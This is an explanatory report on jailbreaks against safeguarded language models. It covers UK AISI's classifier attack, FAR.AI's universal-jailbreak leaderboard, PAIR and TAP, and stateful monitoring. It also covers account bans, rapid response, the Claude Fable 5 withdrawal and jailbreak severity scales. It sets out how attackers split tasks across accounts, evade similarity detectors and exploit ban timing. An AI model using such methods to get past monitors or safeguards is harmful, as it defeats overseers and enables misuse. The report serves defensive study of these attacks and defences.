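| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries | 39.9% | 94.3% |

For Claude, simple follow-up prompting raised the average to 68% and the best score to 80.4%. The averages leave out queries that returned nothing, so a typical single query would have scored lower. But the questions in this test were new to the attack, so the jailbreaks are universal. If someone used the $330 jailbreak on 1,000 questions, its development cost would be 33 cents per question. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard of its prize programme.

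The dollar figures cover only the queries. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, reports that development took months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. UK AISI has withheld the successful prompts, the code and some other details.

The tests also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The companies would probably have closed ordinary accounts long before the search finished, because it set off a very large number of flags. Davies and colleagues conclude that providers need batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

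The attack did not address the models' own refusals, so the researchers got past those with a simple jailbreak found by a person, which UK AISI describes as much easier to develop than an attack on the classifiers. They defeated the model and the classifier separately, so the effort required was the sum in the earlier arithmetic rather than the product.

It is unclear whether the attack would have beaten Anthropic's successor system, because it was probably tested against an earlier version. The test on Claude took place on 27 November 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues began running the successor on real traffic on 1 December, at first without blocking anything. Both companies have since reproduced the attack and developed measures against it.

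### Four flagship models compared

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 components of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers sent the attacks through the companies' ordinary interfaces, so they tested each whole system, including any classifiers.

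The requests came from five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Every attack was first tested on eight requests from each area, and those that did well were tested on larger sets. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it ultimately succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
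|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, because the search never succeeded on those two models. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

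The same press release states that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but this is true only of universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues report that the expert's combinations raised the average success rate on every model, so these two models, the strongest, must have given at least a few replies that the judges scored as successes.

A count of zero also doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists. After 1,000 random attacks without a success, the true share of attacks that succeed could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. A larger search might find a universal jailbreak, if any exist.

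Compared with human labels, the automated judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones. If they missed that share everywhere, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would have scored about 61% and fallen short of the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too low. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct. They do not expect wrong answers to protect anyone, because recent research found that the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable.

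Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none of those ten was universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues attribute the difference between companies to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, and the size of the gap is hard to explain by chance or by errors in the judging. But the test was based only on the final replies, so it can't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the models' refusal training. It does show that an attacker whom one company stops may be able to get the same help from another.

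### Have PAIR or TAP beaten these systems?

No result described so far shows PAIR or TAP alone defeating a purpose-built classifier system. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues knew of no earlier automated attack that had found a universal jailbreak against either system they tested. They list PAIR and TAP among the attacks that rely on natural-language feedback, which a classifier's block does not provide.

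A refinement attack can still run against such a system, but when stock refusals are the only feedback, PAIR becomes close to repeated sampling with varied prompts. If each prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing every layer, PAIR would succeed on about 0.9% of requests with its 90 queries, and TAP would succeed on about 3.3% if it used all 340 of its queries.

A refinement attack that got an answer to one question would not be a universal jailbreak, and a person with a long series of questions would have to run a new search for each. Anthropic's tests and FAR.AI's leaderboard count universal jailbreaks, so their results don't show how often a refinement attack might get a single answer.

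Limited testing also helps explain the lack of a success. McKenzie and colleagues used PAP, and Timm and colleagues left out every attack that searches against the live target because these cost too much to run at that scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress.

*aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests, ran PAIR on fairly recent models. On a scale where 100 is the most resistant, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20. The order resembles the one on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but it is weak evidence about the classifiers, which cover only a few subjects. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 98, so a model can apparently resist PAIR very well without a commercial provider's classifiers.

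More recently, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. The article gives no figures and does not name the attacks.

PAIR and TAP may be more useful to an attacker as one part of a larger attack than on their own. In UK AISI's test, the classifiers were the hard part to get past, and an ordinary jailbreak was enough for the model behind them. Refinement attacks like PAIR and TAP were designed to find such jailbreaks.

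## Defences that look beyond a single exchange

A refinement attack usually fails several times before it succeeds. PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna took ten messages on average, about nine of which failed, and all ten had the same objective. A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect this pattern. A provider that keeps records can search them for repeated attempts at the same objective, then close the account, ask for identification or retrain the filter.

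### Origins in image classification

Researchers call this approach stateful detection, because the detector keeps a record of earlier queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed it for image classifiers, to stop attackers from making adversarial examples. These are pictures altered so slightly that a person would still recognise them but the classifier mislabels them. Without the classifier's weights, an attacker typically has to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures and check the label each time.

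The detector stores each user's recent queries. A neural network converts every picture into 256 numbers, its encoding, and gives similar encodings to pictures that look alike, even if one is rotated or brighter. For a new picture with encoding e, the detector calculates the average distance to the k nearest stored encodings:

D(e) = (1/k) Σ ‖e − eᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest

If D falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the provider can ban the account. Chen and colleagues used k = 50 and set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.

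Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they were detected often. The one that needed fewer queries used 14,720 on average and triggered 288 detections, or one every 51 queries. That is close to the maximum rate, since the detector needs 50 stored pictures before it can flag anything and can clear its store after each detection. If the attacker lost an account with every detection, making one adversarial example would require 288 accounts.

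Chen and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the detector. The most effective one used a second neural network to disguise each query. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, so the weakened defence still hindered the attacker. Later attacks have done better against such detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) cites several that evade similarity checks, and proposes that detectors also look for patterns over time in the classifier's answers.

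### From pictures to prompts

An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to one picture, because the result must still look like the original, but PAIR prompts may have little in common except their objective. One stream may use role-play, for example, and another an appeal to authority. Honest requests can also be very similar to each other. A kitchenware chatbot might receive hundreds of questions about kettles every day, so a cluster of them is weak evidence of an attack.

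A text monitor can also use how suspicious each message looks. Six related, slightly suspicious messages in an afternoon are stronger evidence than one. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines suspiciousness with similarity between requests. It scores each request for suspiciousness, then converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning and places the request in the nearest cluster of earlier requests, which may come from any account. If the request scores high enough, or enough suspicious requests build up in the cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

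Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking tasks that an attacker had divided among several accounts, hidden in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same refusal rate caught 55%. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, both monitors caught more of the attacks.

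The stateful monitor was better, but its 1.47% refusal rate on harmless conversations is nearly 30 times the rate Anthropic reports for its newest classifier system. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that means 14,700 refusals. A provider might therefore prefer to use such a monitor to select cases for review rather than to block requests.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Over two months, six testers produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They often reused variants of one jailbreak on different accounts, and the monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. A refinement attack also produces many variants, so the monitor might catch it the same way. However, none of the four kinds of attack Brown and colleagues describe is an automated search like PAIR or TAP.

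### Traffic from many accounts

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate store for each user, so an attacker with many accounts can divide the queries among them. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers 50 cooperating accounts that each send no more queries than a typical user. If a monitor found all 50 among 100,000 accounts but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 1,050 accounts, and fewer than one in 20 would belong to the attacker.

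Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to link requests by meaning alone, without account data. Their system targets tasks that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. One encoder learns to place the pieces of a harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects. A second encoder, without this training, helps prevent the system from mistaking honest users with a shared interest for one attacker. On new tasks, TwinGate detected more than 76% of the harmful aims, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

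In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested ten monitors on tasks that an attacker split across accounts the provider could not link. None could stop these tasks without blocking more than 1% of comparable honest requests. The test was especially hard because the honest requests asked for the same pieces of information as the attacker's. The paper suggests linking identities more reliably, making new ones harder to create, or controlling how people use the answers.

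Refinement attacks should be easier to detect than split tasks. Each PAIR prompt is meant to get the whole forbidden answer, so a good filter has a chance to recognise each attempt, whichever account sends it.

### A limit on flags per account

Suppose a provider closes any account that reaches a fixed number of flags in a month, and its filter flags half of an attacker's messages. A 30-message refinement attack would produce 15 flags, while an attack of 660,000 messages, the number UK AISI used to develop its jailbreak for Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers, would produce 330,000.

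Honest users also receive flags. Suppose an ordinary user sends 1,000 messages a month and the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them, an average of 0.5 flags. A biologist sends only 200 messages, but the filter wrongly flags 5% because the work resembles forbidden research, an average of 10. If these errors are independent, the chance that a user with an average of m flags reaches a limit of L is approximately

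P(flags ≥ L) = 1 − Σ e⁻ᵐ mʲ / j!, summed over j = 0 … L − 1

The table shows how many accounts each attack would need and what share of honest users would lose their accounts each month.

| Flags before a ban | Accounts for 30 messages | Accounts for 660,000 messages | Ordinary users banned | Biologists banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 110,000 | 1.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 33,000 | almost none | 54% |
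| 50 | 1 | 6,600 | almost none | almost none |

A limit of 50 makes the long attack far more expensive and bans almost no honest users. If each account cost $5, the attacker would spend $33,000 on accounts, 100 times what UK AISI's queries cost. An attacker could run the short attack three times in a month without reaching the limit.

A limit of 10 would interrupt the short attack, but the attacker would still have PAIR's history after a ban and could finish from a second account. The same limit would cost more than half of the biologists their accounts. Chen and colleagues' detector would not help against this attack either, because with k = 50 it cannot flag a sequence of 30 queries.

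Limits on flags therefore work best alongside a strong classifier. If each message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who sent 30 messages would succeed only about 0.3% of the time. Success would take 10,000 messages on average, which would produce 5,000 flags and use up 100 accounts at a limit of 50 flags per account.

The calculation probably understates the harm to honest users, because false flags are not independent in practice. A student working on one wrongly flagged document could receive dozens of flags in an hour.

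### Bans, identity checks and tiered access

A ban hinders an attacker only as much as getting another account is difficult. Identity checks can make it harder, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests verification strong enough to keep people from easily creating multiple accounts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might combine these measures. The developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. Staff may report the worst cases to the authorities.

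Bans are awkward to test because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose two separate tests. In the main test, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open but tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which sets the size of the penalty. If a tester needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost 12 accounts, each taking eight hours to replace, the total time would be 40 + (12 × 8) = 136 hours.

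The paper proposes this method but does not measure the effect of bans on a real service. Some ways of getting an account are illegal, so the developer would have to rely partly on expert judgement.

Tiered access addresses the problem of legitimate biologists being banned. A provider could check a medical researcher's identity and purpose, then offer a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, while keeping strict filters for everyone else. However, an approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that providers require such users to follow good security practices and watch for warning signs such as access from an unexpected location. It accepts that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when the work is classified.

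A developer that can't reliably identify trusted users may block legitimate work along with misuse. Anthropic says in its 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards that it expects to block penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their own systems, until it has better controls on access. Neither Anthropic nor the Frontier Model Forum gives a figure for how much misuse tiered access prevents.

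### What refusals and bans reveal

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. This might also have hindered UK AISI's attack, because the classifier's blocks would have been harder to tell from the model's own refusals. But an honest user would not know whether to rephrase the question or apply for wider access.

The timing of a ban also reveals information. An attacker can send chosen pictures, note which one leads to a ban, and learn from this what the detector classifies as similar. Chen and colleagues, who built the detector, calculate that the best strategy would reveal about 5.6 bits per account, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

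To reduce how much the timing of a ban reveals, a provider could wait to ban a flagged account until its total number of queries reached the next power of two. For an account that sends at most 2²⁰ queries (about a million), a ban could then fall at only 21 points, so it would reveal at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. However, an attacker who kept searching might need only half as many accounts, because each would stay open longer. In this calculation, the provider gives up a lot of protection to hide little more than one bit. A shorter delay would allow fewer extra queries but hide less.

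### Rapid response

A provider that discovers a new jailbreak can train its filter to block similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the provider has seen very few examples of the jailbreak.

Suppose the kitchenware shop finds that a prompt about needing a spare part gets its chatbot to name a rival's kettle. A language model would summarise how the prompt worked, then write new prompts in the same style about rival toasters and mixers. The shop would train its input filter on these prompts and ordinary customer questions.

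Peng and colleagues did this for six kinds of attack, including PAIR, and generated 1,000 new prompts for each. They used Llama Guard 2 as the filter for three models, including GPT-4o. After they trained the filter on variants of one example of each attack, the average success rate of new prompts from the same attacks fell by a factor of more than 240. For versions of the attacks that were not used in training, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

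The researchers checked the effect on honest users with a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the training barely increased refusals on it. But a filter trained on requests for spare parts could still refuse many customers who really need one, and a test on general conversations might not reveal that.

Generating more variants of each example greatly improved the defence, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. A provider could therefore produce much of the training data with a fairly cheap model.

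An attacker might still succeed with unfamiliar versions of a jailbreak. If the jailbreak once worked on half of all requests, a 15-fold reduction would leave a success rate of about 3%, and an attacker with 30 independent tries would still succeed about 60% of the time. The researchers appear to have prepared their test prompts in advance, so the results do not measure how well PAIR would do if it searched against the retrained filter.

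Rapid response also starts only after someone notices a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can identify harmful replies afterwards, using checks that are too slow or expensive to run during the conversation. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical system, the developer retrains its models every 24 hours on new jailbreaks found by its classifiers, reported online, or submitted for a reward. An attacker who wanted only one answer might get it before the next update.

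### Using attacks to build defences

Developers can run PAIR or TAP on their own products and use the results to train and test safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of training as a basic defence that may miss new attacks and can leave developers and attackers continually responding to each other. Peng and colleagues distinguish automated red-teaming, which looks for new and varied jailbreaks, from their own method, which generates more examples of a known one. A developer could combine the two by using PAIR to find a weakness and another model to write hundreds of prompts that exploit it.

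The training data also needs harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. If every prompt from someone posing as a kettle owner were labelled harmful, the filter might learn to block genuine kettle owners too. To train TwinGate, Sun and colleagues used the same models to split both harmful and harmless tasks, which made it harder for the detector to succeed by recognising a particular model's writing style.

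The judge's errors can also corrupt the data, because each false positive trains the filter to block something harmless. Checking a sample by hand would reduce the problem.

Developers need to train and test the filter on different requests, or it may have memorised the subjects. Peng and colleagues used different forbidden requests in each set. But even a fresh set of saved prompts is only a static test, so developers also have to run the search again with the new filter in place.

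Developers can search more thoroughly than most attackers because they can exempt their own accounts from bans and give testers access to internal scores. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, so that the results err on the side of caution.

### What companies use and what outsiders have tested

Anthropic says its safeguards in 2026 include access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as well as classifiers. It also invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. In its post on those safeguards, Anthropic does not give a detection rate for the monitoring or say how quickly it closes an attacker's account.

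One case shows that records from multiple sessions can expose misuse. Brown and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against 30 organisations around the world. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent, but Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The case doesn't show how many similar operations went unnoticed.

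Outsiders have tested classifiers much more thoroughly than bans or monitoring. UK AISI says the companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts used the same way. This prediction is reasonable but untested, because UK AISI's own accounts were exempt from bans. UK AISI is working with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their new measures against its attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard does not measure how soon a provider would stop a persistent attacker.

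### Privacy, transferred prompts and open models

To monitor across conversations, a provider has to keep information that users may not want kept. Chen and colleagues reduce the intrusion by storing encodings instead of pictures and deleting them after a set time. An encoding may still reveal something about the original, and early deletion makes detection easier to avoid. If the provider deletes queries after 100 hours, an attacker who would otherwise trigger 97 detections has to spread the search over 9,700 hours, more than a year. With deletion after ten hours, the same search would take about 40 days.

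A monitor also has nothing to detect if the attacker develops a prompt on another model and sends only the finished version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend combining their detector with training that makes the classifier more robust. In their tests, this training reduced the success of one transferred attack from 59% to 16%, but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 8% to 15%.

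Few of the prompts that TAP found on GPT-4 worked on Claude 3 Opus, so an attacker facing a resistant system may still have to search for prompts on that system directly. But an attacker who needs to make only a few corrections to a transferred prompt might never reach a limit on flags. Defenders would then have to rely on the filter that judges each exchange, or find the harmful reply in the logs afterwards.

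None of these defences applies to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, where there is no provider to keep logs or close accounts. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, because fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Before releasing the weights, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. This reduces some abilities, but a user can supply the missing knowledge later. Much of the material is also useful in medicine or computer security. Other protections can act outside the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used to design them.

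Safeguards on a closed model can still be worthwhile if the model has abilities that open models lack. Anthropic applies this reasoning to software flaws. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is more willing to let it help with flaws that they can. As open models improve, closed models will have fewer exclusive abilities, so monitoring closed models will give less protection.

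## From a bypass to harm: rating and disclosing jailbreaks

An attack success rate measures how often an attack gets forbidden answers, not how much harm those answers could do. A jailbreak that works on every request adds little danger if other tools give the same answers freely, while a prompt that works only once could be serious if it reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. In June 2026, a disagreement over how dangerous one jailbreak was took Claude Fable 5 out of service for almost three weeks.

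### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

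A report of these findings reached the US government, which on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

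The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says the controls lasted 19 days, apparently counting both the first and last days.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in close collaboration with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It presents these as its own commitments rather than conditions for the model's return.

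It is not public whether a person or a program found the technique. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes it as a simple rewording, which a person could have thought of without an automated search.

Anthropic disputed from the start that the jailbreak was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code.

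The government's reasons are less well documented. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. It also mentions researchers at several companies besides Amazon.

Most of the public technical evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in rating the bypass as minor. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the demonstration code complicates Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, because in July the company listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it means to block. Its argument depends on the other models being able to write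 the same code.

### The safety margin and its costs

Anthropic also calls the jailbreak minor because it got help only with requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifier blocks as a precaution. A prompt that gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary gets help only with these requests.

The kitchenware shop could do the same by blocking every question about other makes of kettle, including questions about descaling them. A customer who got descaling advice past the filter would have bypassed a safeguard without learning the name of a rival's product.

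Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gives access to a whole class of such help. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The margin burdens honest users. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks a large fraction of a category that it considers mainly defensive, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifier added after Amazon's report also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic classes this work as benign and gives no figure for the increase. Because other models can find many of the same flaws, the margin may sometimes slow defenders without keeping anything from attackers.

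An attacker who keeps trying could still get past safeguards that block 99% of attempts. Anthropic says that in the few cases where the technique works, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. It also relies on monitoring to catch repeated attempts, and requires that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's four scores

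In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with industry partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. Help that speeds up an expert scores higher than help that is useful only to a novice. The score falls if the model produces many wrong answers, since the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the right ones. Breadth is the number of targets or tasks on which the technique works, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

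Ease of weaponisation measures the effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the calculated level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. The calculated level is a minimum, and the rater can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

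Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The rating can change even if the model's behaviour does not. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before then would have provided a large capability gain. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because ordinary scanners now detect the flaw.

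According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal produced no capability gain, so it would also rate CJS-0. A rater who doubted that account would have to repeat the comparison with other models, and the result could depend on which models and flaws the rater chose.

Some scales leave out capability gain. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty (a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws), scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with up to 2.5 points for the share of vendors affected, 1.5 for the share of models affected, 3 for adaptability across subjects and 3 for the fidelity of the output. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and produces output with an average fidelity of 80%. It scores 1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95 points.

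This formula gives higher scores for reach and faithful output. A jailbreak that extracted textbook facts from every vendor's models could therefore score highly on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's. 0DIN's scale may still suit its purpose, which includes sorting hundreds of submissions a month, according to the company's *JEF Framework Expansion*.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, has since released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Kumari described in November 2026. The Forum kept Anthropic's four axes under slightly different names: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It also kept the moving baseline, so the rating counts only what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

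According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, each axis runs from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope determine the jailbreak's severity, and the two measures of ease determine its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together produce a rating from low to critical.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
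| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. This appears to stop a jailbreak that offers little new ability from being rated highly because it is broad and easy to use. In Anthropic's draft, a gain of zero has the same effect, but any higher gain is added to the other scores. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, though it can be handled through ordinary procedures.

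Tom's Hardware called the two schemes "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

CNAS proposed four different axes in June: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks corresponds roughly to capability gain, and diffusion to discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in the other scales, measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS reports that UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend the jailbreak to agent tasks.

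### Rating a prompt and rating a search

Refinement attacks are hard to place on these scales because they produce prompts for one request at a time. Suppose PAIR finds a prompt that makes a guarded model reveal one flaw in one program, and a separate automated search finds a universal jailbreak for hacking tasks. The table applies Anthropic's axes to these two invented cases, and its ratings are unofficial.

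| Axis | Narrow prompt found by refinement | Universal jailbreak found by automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero if other models find the same flaw, high if only top experts could | High if the model keeps most of its ability |
| Breadth | Zero | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate, because the attacker must still exploit the flaw | High if the model can also carry out the later steps |
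| Discoverability | Low for this exact prompt | Low while the search is costly and private, full if someone posts the jailbreak |

The universal jailbreak would normally rate much higher. But if the narrow prompt revealed an unknown flaw in software that banks and hospitals use, a rater could raise the prompt's level because of that one output. Answer quality matters in both cases, because an attacker gains less from a jailbreak that makes the model less accurate.

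The rating also depends on whether the rater scores the prompt or the search program that found it. A prompt found by PAIR has no breadth, but the attacker can run the program again for the next flaw, and the method is public. A rater who scored each prompt separately might record a series of low scores and miss the attacker's overall ability. Scores for breadth and discoverability would be higher if the rater scored PAIR itself, but the rating would apply only to a particular target. For instance, FAR.AI's random search cheaply found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 but found none on Fable 5.

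None of Anthropic's axes directly measures what the jailbroken model is connected to. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access. The same jailbreak might produce only text from a simple chatbot but expose customer records if the model can open a company's files.

### Reporting and publishing jailbreaks

Publishing a jailbreak warns users and pressures the developer to fix it. It also gives the technique to attackers, who can use it on every vulnerable model until its developer fixes it. With a bug bounty, the developer instead rewards a researcher for reporting the jailbreak privately and has time to respond.

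The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI broadly welcomed programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses when OpenAI and Anthropic launched theirs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two bodies expected the programmes to help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and to encourage responsible disclosure. They advised developers to define a programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launching it, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Jailbreaks can be difficult to reproduce because some succeed partly by chance.

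The two agencies also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme does not make a model safe. They left open how public the programmes should be and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used.

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that the current programmes are too secretive. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a researcher must be admitted to the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on unpublished criteria. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent.

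Such an agreement may also prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Developers also grade the reports themselves, and they have a reason to play down findings that would embarrass them.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, although it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the Fable 5 withdrawal, and want the same terms for biological and chemical risks.

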